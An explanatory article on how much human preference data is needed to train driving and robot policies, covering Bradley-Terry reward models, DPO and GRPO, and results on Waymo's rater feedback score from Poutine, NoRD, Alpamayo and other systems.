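# How much human preference data is needed to train safe driving and robot behaviour

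## How are human comparisons turned into robot and driving behaviour?

Preference-based training teaches a robot or self-driving car to behave well by asking people which of two movements is better. An engineer shows a person two short clips or planned paths, records the answer, repeats this many times, and uses the answers to adjust the system that controls the machine. The same family of methods shapes chatbot replies, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most of the mathematics carries over. The number of human judgements needed before anyone should trust a machine that can injure people depends on how the training uses those judgements and on what the engineer wants to claim afterwards.

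### Why a driving reward is hard to write by hand

A car that comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road can wait until the oncoming lane is clear, then cross the centre line and pass with a wide margin, or it can squeeze through at once with little room to spare. Most people can say which pass they would rather see. But reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out behaviour and shifts towards whatever earns more points, needs a rule that gives every possible pass a score. Somebody has to decide how many points to add for each metre of clearance and how many to subtract for each second of delay and for crossing the centre line.

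*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what such a rule has to weigh: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear, the passenger's experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. The passenger, the cyclist and the regulator would weigh these differently, and the right weights change with the place. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds the weather and the type of road. Much of a drive's value comes only at its end, so designers are tempted to reward habits along the way that usually go with good driving. Of the 19 papers that Knox and colleagues examined, 13 did this. One rewarded staying near the centre of the lane, which penalises a car for moving over to give a cyclist room.

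The same team then compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nine of the published reward functions allowed the calculation, and seven of them gave the crash the higher total. None of the nine required driving safer than the team's rough estimate of how safely a drunk American aged 16 or 17 drives, though one came from a racing video game, where that standard hardly applies. The reward functions came from academic research, not from cars on sale, but specialists designed them. All eight groups that described their process to the team had tuned the reward by trial and error.

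Comparisons avoid part of this difficulty. Knox and colleagues observe that people find it hard to score trajectories consistently but sometimes find it easy to say which of two is better. Another option is to have the car copy people's demonstrations of good driving. But in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) points out that people struggle to steer a robot arm with many joints, and cites evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

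### From answers to numbers

A *trajectory* is the path and speed of a vehicle or robot over a period, often a few seconds. Formally, it is a sequence of states and actions, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T)$. A *policy* is the trained system that chooses the trajectory or action. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys driving models in which the policy is a single network that turns camera images, navigation commands and the car's own state into a trajectory. A *reward function* $R$ gives each trajectory a number, higher for better behaviour, usually by adding up points over the time steps. A *comparison* is one human judgement of which of two trajectories is better. A *reward model* is a reward function fitted to human judgements.

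People are not perfectly consistent, so the fit needs an assumption about how rewards relate to answers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which the chance of preferring trajectory $A$ to trajectory $B$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}} = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any gap into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the wide pass 3 points and the squeeze 2. The gap is 1, so the odds that a rater prefers the wide pass are $e^1 \approx 2.7$ to 1, a 73% chance. With a gap of 2, the odds rise to about 7.4 to 1, an 88% chance. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings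 predicts how often one beats the other. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies the same formula to pairs of driving trajectories from which annotators pick the more ethically appropriate one.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the answers people actually gave come out as likely as possible. For a preferred trajectory $\tau_w$ and a rejected one $\tau_l$, the training loss is

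$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(\tau_w) - R(\tau_l)\big)$$

averaged over all comparisons. With natural logarithms, the cyclist example gives these values:

| Reward gap in favour of the wide pass | Chance that a rater prefers it | Loss if the rater does | Loss if the rater prefers the squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

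The training loss is higher when a person's choice contradicts the reward model's ranking than when it agrees, and the difference equals the gap between the rewards the model gives the two options. A confident model therefore incurs a large loss when a person disagrees with it, and training adjusts its parameters most strongly where it has the order wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this is logistic regression on reward differences.

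Disagreement among raters helps show how much better one option is, not only which one is better. If 73 raters out of 100 choose the wide pass, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\ln(73/27) \approx 0.99$. If all 100 choose it, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and the data put no upper limit on it. Christiano and colleagues penalise large parameters to restrain the fit. They also assume that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted chance at 95% however wide the gap. *PrefMoE* (2026), a method for learning rewards from comparisons, counts a tie as half a vote for each side, which pulls the gap towards zero.

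The formula uses only the differences between trajectories' scores, so adding the same constant to every score in a scene doesn't change its predictions. A score of 5 from a reward model therefore doesn't show that a trajectory is safe, and a 5 for driving behind a cyclist may not be comparable with a 5 on a motorway.

### Training through a reward model

The older of the two main routes fits a reward model first and then lets a reinforcement learning algorithm pursue it. Christiano and colleagues run it as a loop:

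1. The policy acts, in their case in video games and with simulated robots, and produces trajectories.
2. The program cuts out pairs of clips one or two seconds long and shows them to a person, who picks one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. An answer takes three to five seconds on average.
3. The reward model trains on all the answers so far, using the loss above.
4. The reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that the reward model's total for its trajectories goes up, and the new policy supplies the next clips.

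This method is attractive because the reward model, once fitted, can score millions of trajectories that no person has seen. In these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its surroundings.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a reward model is fitted to predict people's choices between pairs but is then used to train a policy, and a model that predicts well can still produce a poor policy. Suppose that whenever a car passes a cyclist in the data, it leaves between half a metre and two metres of clearance, and raters always prefer more. The reward model may extrapolate that four metres is better still, and the policy then learns to drive onto the far verge to pass the cyclist. This is called *over-optimisation*, where the measured reward rises while true performance falls.

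Engineers have two common defences. They can keep collecting comparisons on what the current policy does, which in Christiano and colleagues' experiments kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. They can also tie the policy to its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a policy trained to imitate people, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

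where the KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. A high price keeps the car close to trajectories like those the raters saw, where the reward model is more likely to be accurate. It also limits how much the car can improve.

### Training on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed it for language models, but the derivation works unchanged for trajectories. It starts from the objective just given, whose best possible policy has a known form in any scene $x$:

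$$\pi^*(\tau \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x) \, e^{R(x,\tau)/\beta}$$

In words, take the starting policy, multiply each trajectory's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, the equation expresses the reward through the policy:

$$R(x,\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

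$Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, because it sums over every possible trajectory. But it is the same for two trajectories in the same scene, and Bradley-Terry needs only the gap, so it cancels. Putting the gap into the loss from before gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\tau_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\tau_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_l \mid x)}\right)$$

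which contains nothing but the policy, its starting point and the human answers.

Suppose the starting policy picks the wide pass with probability 0.2 and the squeeze with probability 0.4, and raters prefer the wide pass. When training begins, the policy being trained is identical to the starting policy, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta = 1$ and training swaps the two probabilities, the implied reward gap becomes $\ln 2 + \ln 2 \approx 1.39$, the predicted chance that raters prefer the wide pass rises to 80%, and the loss falls to 0.22. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same swap implies a gap of only 0.14 and the loss barely falls, so training pushes the policy much further for the same human answer.

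In driving, Yang and colleagues describe the choice of pairs as the central design decision for this route, because the pairs are the only supervision. The policy learns little from two passes that both leave the cyclist plenty of room and differ by a few centimetres. Standard DPO also works from a fixed set of pairs, so unlike the loop above, it does not detect when the adjusted car starts to do something no rater has judged.

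Many recent driving systems use a third algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for the reinforcement learning step. The policy samples a group of trajectories for one scene, and each is scored by a written rule, a reward model, or a measure of closeness to trajectories that people have rated. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes trajectories above the average more likely and those below it less likely. For example, four trajectories with scores of 8, 6, 6 and 4 have an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the best gets +1.41, the worst gets −1.41 and the middle two get 0. GRPO needs less compute because it doesn't use a second network to estimate how good a situation is. If all four trajectories score 7, the update is zero. Yang and colleagues report that this happens often in driving,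 because policies that imitate people sample similar trajectories, and nearly all of them score well in routine scenes.

### What counts as one piece of data

"Five hundred preference labels" can mean very different amounts of evidence. Bıyık puts the ceiling for a comparison at one bit, the information in a single yes-or-no answer, and the ceiling for a label such as "bad", "neutral" or "good" at the base-2 logarithm of the number of labels. The same counting covers the other formats:

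| What the rater does | Possible answers | Ceiling in bits | Pairs it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | 2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Grades one trajectory on three levels | 3 | 1.6 | none alone |
| Picks the best of four | 4 | 2.0 | 3 |
| Ranks four | 24 | 4.6 | 6 |
| Scores three, each from 0 to 10 | 1,331 | 10.4 | up to 3 |

The bottom row is an example of a *rated scene*, one driving moment in which people have scored several candidate trajectories. A ranking of $k$ trajectories implies $k(k-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons but carries at most $\log_2 k!$ bits of information, because some comparisons follow from others. For example, a rater who ranks the wide pass above waiting, and waiting above the squeeze, has also ranked the wide pass above the squeeze. The Plackett-Luce model, the usual extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings, treats a ranking of four as three successive choices,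 first the best of all four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two.

Real answers carry less information than these maximums. An answer the engineer could have predicted with 99% confidence carries about 0.08 bits, and an answer about two indistinguishable passes carries no information about the reward. Scores have a high maximum in the table, but part of the extra information is about each rater's own idea of what a 7 means. Comparisons can also distinguish between two trajectories that would both get the label "good". Bıyık uses rankings because of a theoretical result that pairwise comparisons, however many are collected, can fail to separate people with different reward functions when the dataset doesn't record who gave each answer.

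The number of comparisons also depends on the length of what people watch. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work in which people judged whole trajectories, yet used less than ten times as much human time, because their clips were so short. The number of labels also doesn't show their *coverage*, meaning how well the labelled trajectories represent those the trained policy will meet or produce. Ranking four trajectories in each of 84 scenes yields 504 pairs from only 84 situations, whereas making one comparison in each of 500 separate scenes yields about as many pairs from far more situations.

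### Adjusting a policy, learning a reward, showing safety

The amount of preference data needed also depends on the goal, and adjusting an already competent policy needs the least. A car that has learnt to drive by imitating people already waits, passes widely or squeezes through in some proportion, and the preference data only has to change the proportions. The 479 human-rated scenes that improved an already capable driving model in 2025 are an example. However, as Yang and colleagues explain, reinforcement learning cannot improve a manoeuvre that the policy never samples.

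Recovering a reward function that holds in new situations is harder, because very different reward functions can rank everything the raters saw in the same order. Suppose the reward is $w$ points per metre of clearance minus one point per second of delay, and that on an open road a wide pass gives 0.7 metres more clearance than a close one but takes one second longer. The wide pass is then 6 points better with $w = 10$ and 13 points better with $w = 20$. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that more than 99% of raters will prefer it either way, so a few hundred answers can hardly distinguish the two values, and a car trained on either one passes wide. But if oncoming traffic means the car must wait ten seconds to pass wide, the delay takes away 10 points. The extra clearance is worth 7 points with $w = 10$, so the car squeezes through, and 14 points with $w = 20$, so it waits.

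Bıyık measures the two kinds of success separately. "Alignment" is how closely the learned weights match the person's true ones, and "relative reward" is how much that person would value the resulting behaviour. In the example, the two weightings have an alignment of 0.999 out of a possible 1, but the car makes opposite decisions under them.

Collecting more comparisons of the same sort does not show that the car is safe. Knox and colleagues explain why with a gamble in which staying parked scores 0 points, a successful trip 10 and a crash −90. A car that maximises its expected reward will then accept one crash for every nine successful trips. If a crash scores −10 million instead, the car will accept one for every million. Both versions rank the three outcomes in the same order, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that practically every rater will prefer staying parked to crashing, whether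 the gap is 90 points or 10 million. More answers to that question therefore do not reveal which penalty is right.

Even a reward with the right penalty would not show how often the trained policy crashes. Many driving benchmarks are *open-loop*, meaning they score the policy's plan against a recording, where the car's actions don't affect what happens next. Small steering errors therefore can't build up, and a cyclist can't wobble in response to a close pass. Yang and colleagues accept such scores only as auxiliary indicators of driving quality. *Closed-loop* tests let the policy drive in surroundings that respond to its actions. They measure kilometres driven and collisions, and no number of preference labels can be converted into those measurements.

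## What did fewer than 500 rated driving scenes achieve?

In 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, ran a research competition on difficult driving situations. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) describes one entry, a driving model of the same name adjusted with human ratings of 479 scenes. The model scored 7.99 on Waymo's hidden test, on a scale from 4 to 10, and came first. The version trained without the ratings scored 7.91 and came second. How much that 0.08 gain matters depends on how Waymo collected the ratings, how it turns them into a score, and how well the model already drove.

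### How Waymo collected the ratings

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset behind the competition. The dataset has 4,021 recordings of 20 seconds each, some from self-driving cars and some from cars driven by people. Each recording includes video from eight cameras, the car's recent movements and an instruction to go straight, left or right. Waymo divided the recordings into 2,037 for training, 479 for validation (checking a model during development) and 1,505 for the test. It has published ratings only for the validation recordings.

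Waymo wanted situations that ordinary driving seldom produces. It used hand-written rules and a language model to search driving logs for eleven categories of scene, including roadworks, cyclists losing control, vehicles cutting in and furniture on the road. The software picked out 6,888 miles from one batch of 6.39 million, or 0.1%. People then checked the selection and kept 30% of it, so about 0.03% of the miles met Waymo's criteria for a difficult situation. This figure shows how far a fleet must drive to find more scenes like these, but it isn't a crash rate.

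A labeller watches the whole recording, decides what the car should do, and marks the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the cameras show the problem. Waymo asks for a frame in which the car has already started to respond, for example by braking. A policy also receives the car's last four seconds of movement, which may hint that something is wrong. The ratings therefore probably test the choice of response more than the ability to notice a hazard in time.

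Next, a motion-prediction model proposes up to 64 trajectories for the following five seconds. Software groups them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, then gives the labeller a varied selection, usually fewer than 12. The labeller picks three, at least one of which must be good driving. The other two should handle the situation differently, even if less well.

Each of the three trajectories starts with 10 points. Raters take off 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficient driving. The deductions add up, and raters can take off more when a trajectory has several faults. They can also see how everyone else in the recording moved next, so they can check whether a trajectory would have met a pedestrian halfway across the road. The best of the three always scores at least 6, which Waymo treats as the minimum for safe and feasible driving.

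Unlike plain comparisons, Waymo's scoring rules specify how much danger lowers a score, but the deduction is small. Applied literally, they give 8 both to a trajectory whose only fault is a near miss and to one that brakes needlessly and then drives too slowly. A collision would usually break several rules and lose more points, but the rules don't treat collisions separately. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, cautions that preference labels depend on the instructions raters receive and on how the scenario is framed.

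Altogether, the 479 scenes hold 1,437 scored trajectories, which imply at most 1,437 pairwise comparisons.

### How the rater feedback score works

People rated three trajectories per scene, but a policy can plan countless others. The *rater feedback score* (RFS) covers those by measuring how close a plan comes to a trajectory that people rated highly. For each rated trajectory $i$, with human score $s_i$, Waymo compares its position with the plan's position 3 seconds and 5 seconds ahead. It divides the gap along the direction of travel, $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$, and the sideways gap, $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$, by their tolerances, and keeps the larger result:

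$$d_i(t) = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}}, \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

A plan within both tolerances gets the full human score. Outside them, the score shrinks tenfold for each further multiple of the tolerance. Waymo takes the best result from the three trajectories at each time, averages the two times, and raises anything below 4 to 4:

$$\text{RFS} = \max\left(4,\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t \in \{3,\,5\}} \max_i \; s_i \cdot 0.1^{\max(d_i(t) - 1,\ 0)}\right)$$

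The tolerances depend on the rated trajectory's initial speed. They are half their full size below 1.4 m/s, grow steadily between 1.4 and 11 m/s, and stay at full size from 11 m/s upwards.

| Initial speed | Tolerance at 3 s (along / sideways) | Tolerance at 5 s (along / sideways) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 m/s or more | 4.0 m / 1.0 m | 7.2 m / 1.8 m |
| 6.2 m/s | 3.0 m / 0.75 m | 5.4 m / 1.35 m |
| Below 1.4 m/s | 2.0 m / 0.5 m | 3.6 m / 0.9 m |

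Suppose raters gave 10 to a trajectory that starts at 6.2 m/s, about 22 km/h. The scaling factor is $0.5 + 0.5 \times (6.2 - 1.4)/(11 - 1.4) = 0.75$, as in the middle row. A policy plans the same path but is 4.5 metres ahead at both 3 and 5 seconds, with no other rated trajectory nearby. At 3 seconds, the error is 1.5 times the tolerance, so the score is $10 \times 0.1^{0.5} = 3.16$. At 5 seconds, the same error is within the tolerance, so the score is 10. The average of the two scores is 6.58.

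Published descriptions of RFS differ slightly. In *NTR*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), whose later model competes on the same test, apply the floor of 4 at each time before averaging, which would change 6.58 to 7. Like Rowe and colleagues, they also describe scoring a plan against the *nearest* rated trajectory, whereas Xu and colleagues use the *highest* of the scores from the three rated trajectories.

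The choice between the nearest-trajectory rule and the highest-score rule can matter for safety. Suppose a car passes a cyclist at 11 m/s, and raters gave 10 to a wide pass and 2 to one that goes 1.1 metres closer. If a policy plans exactly the close pass, the nearest-trajectory rule gives it 2, which the floor raises to 4. The highest-score rule gives it 7.9 at 3 seconds, where it is just outside the good trajectory's tolerance, and 10 at 5 seconds, where it is well inside, for an average of 9.0. Such close pairs should be uncommon, because labellers look for three different trajectories. Waymo scores every entry to the hidden test itself, so the ranking there follows one rule whatever the papers describe. But teams that compute RFS themselves as a training reward could be rewarding different driving behaviour.

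Waymo calculates the score for a whole dataset by averaging the scene scores within each of the eleven categories and then averaging the eleven results, so a small category counts as much as a large one.

The older open-loop measure is the average distance between the plan and the path the recorded car took. It penalises a plan for going around a stopped bus if the recorded car waited, even when going around and waiting are both fine. Across 19 competition entries, Xu and colleagues found only a mild link between low distance error and high RFS. WayNet had one of the lowest errors, 2.8 metres, but a lower RFS than most, while HMVLM had a worse error than many and one of the better scores. In the table of results that Li and colleagues compiled, FROST-Drive had a higher RFS than Waymo's own baseline, 7.86 against 7.53, despite a larger average error over five seconds, 3.57 metres against 3.02.

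Xu and colleagues also checked that RFS rises with changes that should improve a model. Training on the new dataset, adding cameras and sampling several answers raised a baseline's score from 7.14 to 7.39 in three steps. This is reasonable evidence that RFS generally tracks driving quality, but showing that cars with a higher RFS hit fewer people would require closed-loop tests. Xu and colleagues chose an open-loop test because realistic camera simulation requires too many resources.

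### What Poutine could do before it used the ratings

Rowe and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters that takes in images and text and produces text. They trained it to imitate recorded driving, first on 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan, then on the 11 hours in Waymo's training recordings. The model writes the car's position at each of the next five seconds as text. For half of the training frames, it also had to name the hazards, explain the manoeuvre and classify it before giving the path. A model with 72 billion parameters wrote the example explanations. It was given the path the car went on to take, so it only had to explain a known outcome. This stage produced Poutine-Base and used no human ratings.

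They then ran GRPO on the 479 rated scenes. The model sampled eight trajectories for each scene, and the reward for each trajectory was its rescaled RFS plus a reward for writing the path in the correct format. Training ran for 2,000 steps with a batch size of 32 and took 12 hours on four A100 processors. If the batch size counts trajectories, training used 64,000 of them and repeated each scene about 17 times. If it counts scenes, both figures are eight times higher. Either way, 1,437 human scores were enough to grade at least 64,000 trajectories that no rater had seen.

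Rowe and colleagues report these scores on the validation scenes, all of them without any training on the ratings:

| Model | Validation RFS |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters, no driving data | 5.59 |
| Japanese driving only | 7.74 |
| Waymo driving only | 7.95 |
| Both, without the written explanations | 7.94 |
| Both, with the explanations (Poutine-Base) | 8.12 |
| The drive that Waymo recorded | 8.13 |

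With imitation training alone, the model scored about the same as the recorded drive. Even the version trained only on Japanese roads, where traffic keeps left, scored 7.74 on American ones. A larger model didn't make up for a lack of driving data. Without training on that data, the version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters scored 5.40, slightly below the smaller one.

The final model trained on every rated scene, so its score on those scenes would be weak evidence of how well it handles new ones. Rowe and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment, training on 416 of the scenes and testing on the other 63. GRPO raised the test scores of both Poutine-Base and the version without Japanese driving, so the ratings helped on scenes outside the training data. Poutine-Base finished with the higher score, which Rowe and colleagues take to mean that broad imitation training gives reinforcement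 learning a better foundation. But it also started with the higher score, so its final lead doesn't by itself show that it learned more from the ratings.

Driving data raised the validation score by 2.53 points, about thirty times the 0.08 points that the ratings added to the test score. The comparison is inexact because the two gains were measured on different scenes.

### Whether a gain of 0.08 could be luck

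A different set of 1,505 test scenes would have given slightly different averages, by an amount that depends on how much scores vary from scene to scene. A standard deviation of 2 points is a plausible assumption, because scores between 4 and 10 with an average of 8 can't have one above 2.83. Each model's average then has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{1505} \approx 0.05$ if the eleven categories are equally large, and somewhat more if they aren't.

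Poutine and Poutine-Base faced the same scenes, so part of the luck cancels. How much cancels depends on how closely their scores move together:

| Correlation between the two models' scene scores | Standard error of the difference | A gain of 0.08 in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.073 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.052 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.033 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.023 | 3.5 |

Two versions of the same model probably agree on most scenes, so the lower rows are more realistic and the gain probably isn't just due to which scenes were chosen. The experiment with 63 held-out scenes is much noisier, with a standard error of 0.25 for each model's average.

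Chance in training also affects the scores. Li and colleagues trained the same model twice, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training, and got test scores of 7.998 and 7.945. That gap of 0.054 is two thirds of Poutine's gain from the ratings. The comparison is a little unfair to Poutine, because Li's two runs differed from the start, while both versions of Poutine share the same imitation training. Still, with only one run of GRPO, we can't tell how much the gain would change if someone repeated it.

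So the ratings most likely helped a bit. That is useful, given that it took 12 hours of computing and used existing ratings. It fits the easiest of the three goals, adjusting a competent policy.

### What the ratings could not teach

Rowe and colleagues computed the reward in each scene by applying the formula to that scene's three human scores, and never fitted a reward model. The formula cannot score a 480th scene that has no ratings. Only the policy carried over to the hidden test, having learned to drive slightly more like the trajectories that raters liked. The experiment therefore gives no estimate of how many ratings it would take to learn a reward function that can score new situations.

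Poutine was both trained and tested on RFS. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* warns that this sort of post-training can overfit to a metric's thresholds, and RFS has thresholds that a policy could exploit. At 11 m/s or faster, a plan can pass a cyclist a metre closer than the trajectory the raters approved and still score 10. Only the positions at 3 and 5 seconds count, so a swerve at 4 seconds doesn't lower the score if the car is back in place a second later. Training can find these gaps without anyone intending it, and training harder against this reward risks over-optimisation. Poutine's gain on the test doesn't show whether this happened, because the test has the same gaps.

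The floor of 4 causes a more serious problem. A plan that follows a trajectory raters scored 0 for hitting someone gets 4 if no better trajectory is close by, and so does a plan that stops safely but resembles none of the three rated trajectories. In a milder example from Xu and colleagues, raters scored one trajectory that stays in its lane and another that changes lane. A fast plan between the two gets 4 because it resembles neither.

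In GRPO, this floor removes the learning signal where safety depends on it. If four of the eight sampled trajectories hit a pedestrian and the other four stop safely but far from any rated trajectory, all eight get the same reward and the policy doesn't change. If one of the eight instead lands near a trajectory with a score of 7, training favours it and discourages the remaining collisions and safe stops equally. Waymo deliberately included bad trajectories so that the labels would mark the limits of good driving, but the floor gives scores of 0 and 4 the same reward.

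A training reward doesn't have to use the same minimum score as the test. An engineer could add a separate penalty for collisions and use the ratings only to choose among safe plans. Most of the safety would then come from the collision rule rather than from the ratings.

### Whether the choice of reward made the difference

Xu and colleagues compare Poutine with two other competition entries that also started from Qwen2.5. AutoVLA also used GRPO, but its reward was closeness to the recorded path, and it scored 7.556. HMVLM used no reinforcement learning and scored 7.736. Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works, particularly when the reward matches the test measure, and they attribute Poutine's larger gain to using RFS as its reward.

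The explanation is plausible because distance error and RFS are only loosely correlated. But Poutine-Base scored 7.91 before any reinforcement learning, so it already had most of the lead over both rivals. The three models also learned from different driving data and written explanations. Isolating the effect of the reward would require training two copies of the same base model, one with each reward. Preference pairs can also come from a vision-language model, as Yang and colleagues report for VL-DPO.

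In *NORD*, Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model with much less imitation training could catch up through reinforcement learning. Their model, NoRD, imitated 12,000 samples of Waymo driving with no written explanations, then trained on about 450 of the rated scenes. (An appendix instead describes a random 85% of the 479 scenes, which would be 407.) They found that ordinary GRPO improves a weak starting model only slightly, and traced the problem to GRPO's last step, which divides by the group's standard deviation.

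After that division, a group with scores of 8.1, 8.0, 8.0 and 7.9 gets exactly the same updates as one with 8, 6, 6 and 4, so a trivial difference counts as much as one between good and poor driving. The division shrinks updates most in the hard scenes, where a weak model's scores are widely spread because it sometimes succeeds and often fails. Rawal and colleagues switched to Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division. The best and worst trajectories then get +2 and −2 in the widely spread group, but only +0.1 and −0.1 in the close one.

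On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores plans out of 100 for collisions, progress and comfort in a simple simulation, GRPO raised the base model's score from 76.7 to 77.2, and Dr. GRPO raised it to 85.6. The reward is computed by a rule, so Dr. GRPO's gain is evidence about the algorithm, not about human ratings. On Waymo's hidden test, NoRD scored 7.709 after training on a few hundred ratings. This was below HMVLM, which used no reinforcement learning but had far more driving data. NoRD's category scores ranged from 8.31 for manoeuvres on single-lane roads to 6.53 for "spotlight" scenes, which Waymo selected individually for their difficulty.

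### What 120 rated scenes added to a stronger model

Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, used even fewer ratings and left the driving model unchanged. The model, Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, writes an explanation of the scene and then builds a trajectory from it in ten steps. The explanation is often wrong, and sometimes leads to a bad plan even when it is right. Seo and Joa added a small controller that sets how much weight the explanation gets at each step. A weight of 1 leaves its influence on the trajectory as it was, lower weights reduce that influence, and a weight of 2 doubles it.

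To train the controller, they stopped the model at each step, tried every weight, let the model finish the plan after each choice, and recorded the plan's RFS. Because the model was frozen and they kept the random noise fixed, the score exactly measures the result of that choice. With seven weights, ten steps and 120 rated scenes, one pass yields 8,400 measurements without any more human ratings. Training also penalises the controller for moving away from a weight of 1, which keeps it near behaviour that they had measured.

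They kept the other 358 rated scenes for testing:

| Use of the 120 training scenes | RFS on the 358 held-out scenes |
|---|---|
| None (Alpamayo 1.5 unchanged) | 8.236 |
| Fine-tune the part of the model that produces trajectories | 8.191 |
| Train the choice of weights with a GRPO-style method | 8.249 |
| Train the choice of weights with soft actor-critic, another reinforcement learning algorithm | 8.278 |
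| Train the choice of weights on the measured scores | 8.303 |

Fine-tuning the trajectory generator on 120 scenes made it slightly worse, while the methods that adjusted only the weights improved the score. This would be expected if a small number of ratings can support only a small number of adjustments. But the differences are small. If scene scores again have a standard deviation of 2 points and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.9, a difference over 358 scenes has a standard error of 0.047. The gain of 0.067 is then 1.4 standard errors, and the loss from fine-tuning is about one. Seo and Joa also used the same 358 scenes to choose the best of four training stages, which biases the score of 8.303 slightly upward, though all four stages beat the unchanged model.

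They also ran a closed-loop test, which is rarer in this line of work. In Alpasim, the simulator Seo and Joa built their evaluation on, a controller of the same design completed 262 of 300 scenes without an at-fault collision or leaving the road, compared with 252 for the unchanged model. At-fault collisions fell from 13 to 7. But they had trained that controller on distance from the recorded drive, with no human ratings, so the result is encouraging for the method but doesn't test whether the ratings improve safety.

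### The latest scores on the hidden test

With this controller, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 8.135 on Waymo's hidden test, the highest figure among published methods that Seo and Joa list. The previous best was 8.079, from a model named DriveMA-4B. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, report 8.005 for a system that predicts how the scene will develop on one processor while it plans on another. Setting the scores beside the use each system made of human ratings gives no clear pattern:

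| System | Training on human ratings | Hidden-test RFS |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 with the controller | 120 scenes | 8.135 |
| NTR, two models combined | None | 8.046 |
| NTR, better single model | None | 7.998 |
| Poutine | 479 scenes | 7.986 |
| Poutine-Base | None | 7.91 |
| NativeDrive | None (no reinforcement learning) | 7.86 |
| HMVLM | None (no reinforcement learning) | 7.736 |
| NoRD | About 450 scenes | 7.709 |
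| AutoVLA | None (rewarded for closeness to the recorded path) | 7.556 |

The most telling comparison is with NTR, which Li and colleagues trained on the 2,037 training recordings. Waymo has published no ratings for these recordings, though the researchers did shape the targets for NTR's internal scoring of plans to suit RFS. Their main change was an extra training exercise in which the model reconstructs hidden parts of the camera view from its own compact summary of the scene. This raised a matched baseline's score from 7.715 to 7.998, a gain of 0.28. On this test, a better way of learning from unrated video raised the score more than three times as much as Poutine's 479 rated scenes did. The two approaches could be combined, but these results don't show what the ratings would add to NTR.

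Several of these models also score lower on the hidden test than on the validation scenes. Poutine-Base drops from 8.12 to 7.91. *NativeDrive* (2026) reports 7.95 and 7.86, and Alpamayo with its controller drops from 8.30 on the held-out scenes to 8.14. Some of the decline occurs because teams choose their designs by their validation scores. Another likely reason is that Waymo's test includes cities that are in neither public set. The drops, which range from 0.09 to 0.21, are larger than the gains from training on human ratings, which were 0.08 for Poutine and 0.07 for the controller.

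## How many comparisons does theory require?

Poutine's result does not show how many judgements it takes to learn a reward function. Statistical theory gives a number for a simplified case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For seven features and a fixed precision, that number ranges from about 26 comparisons to several thousand, depending on how the engineer picks the questions and how consistently people answer them.

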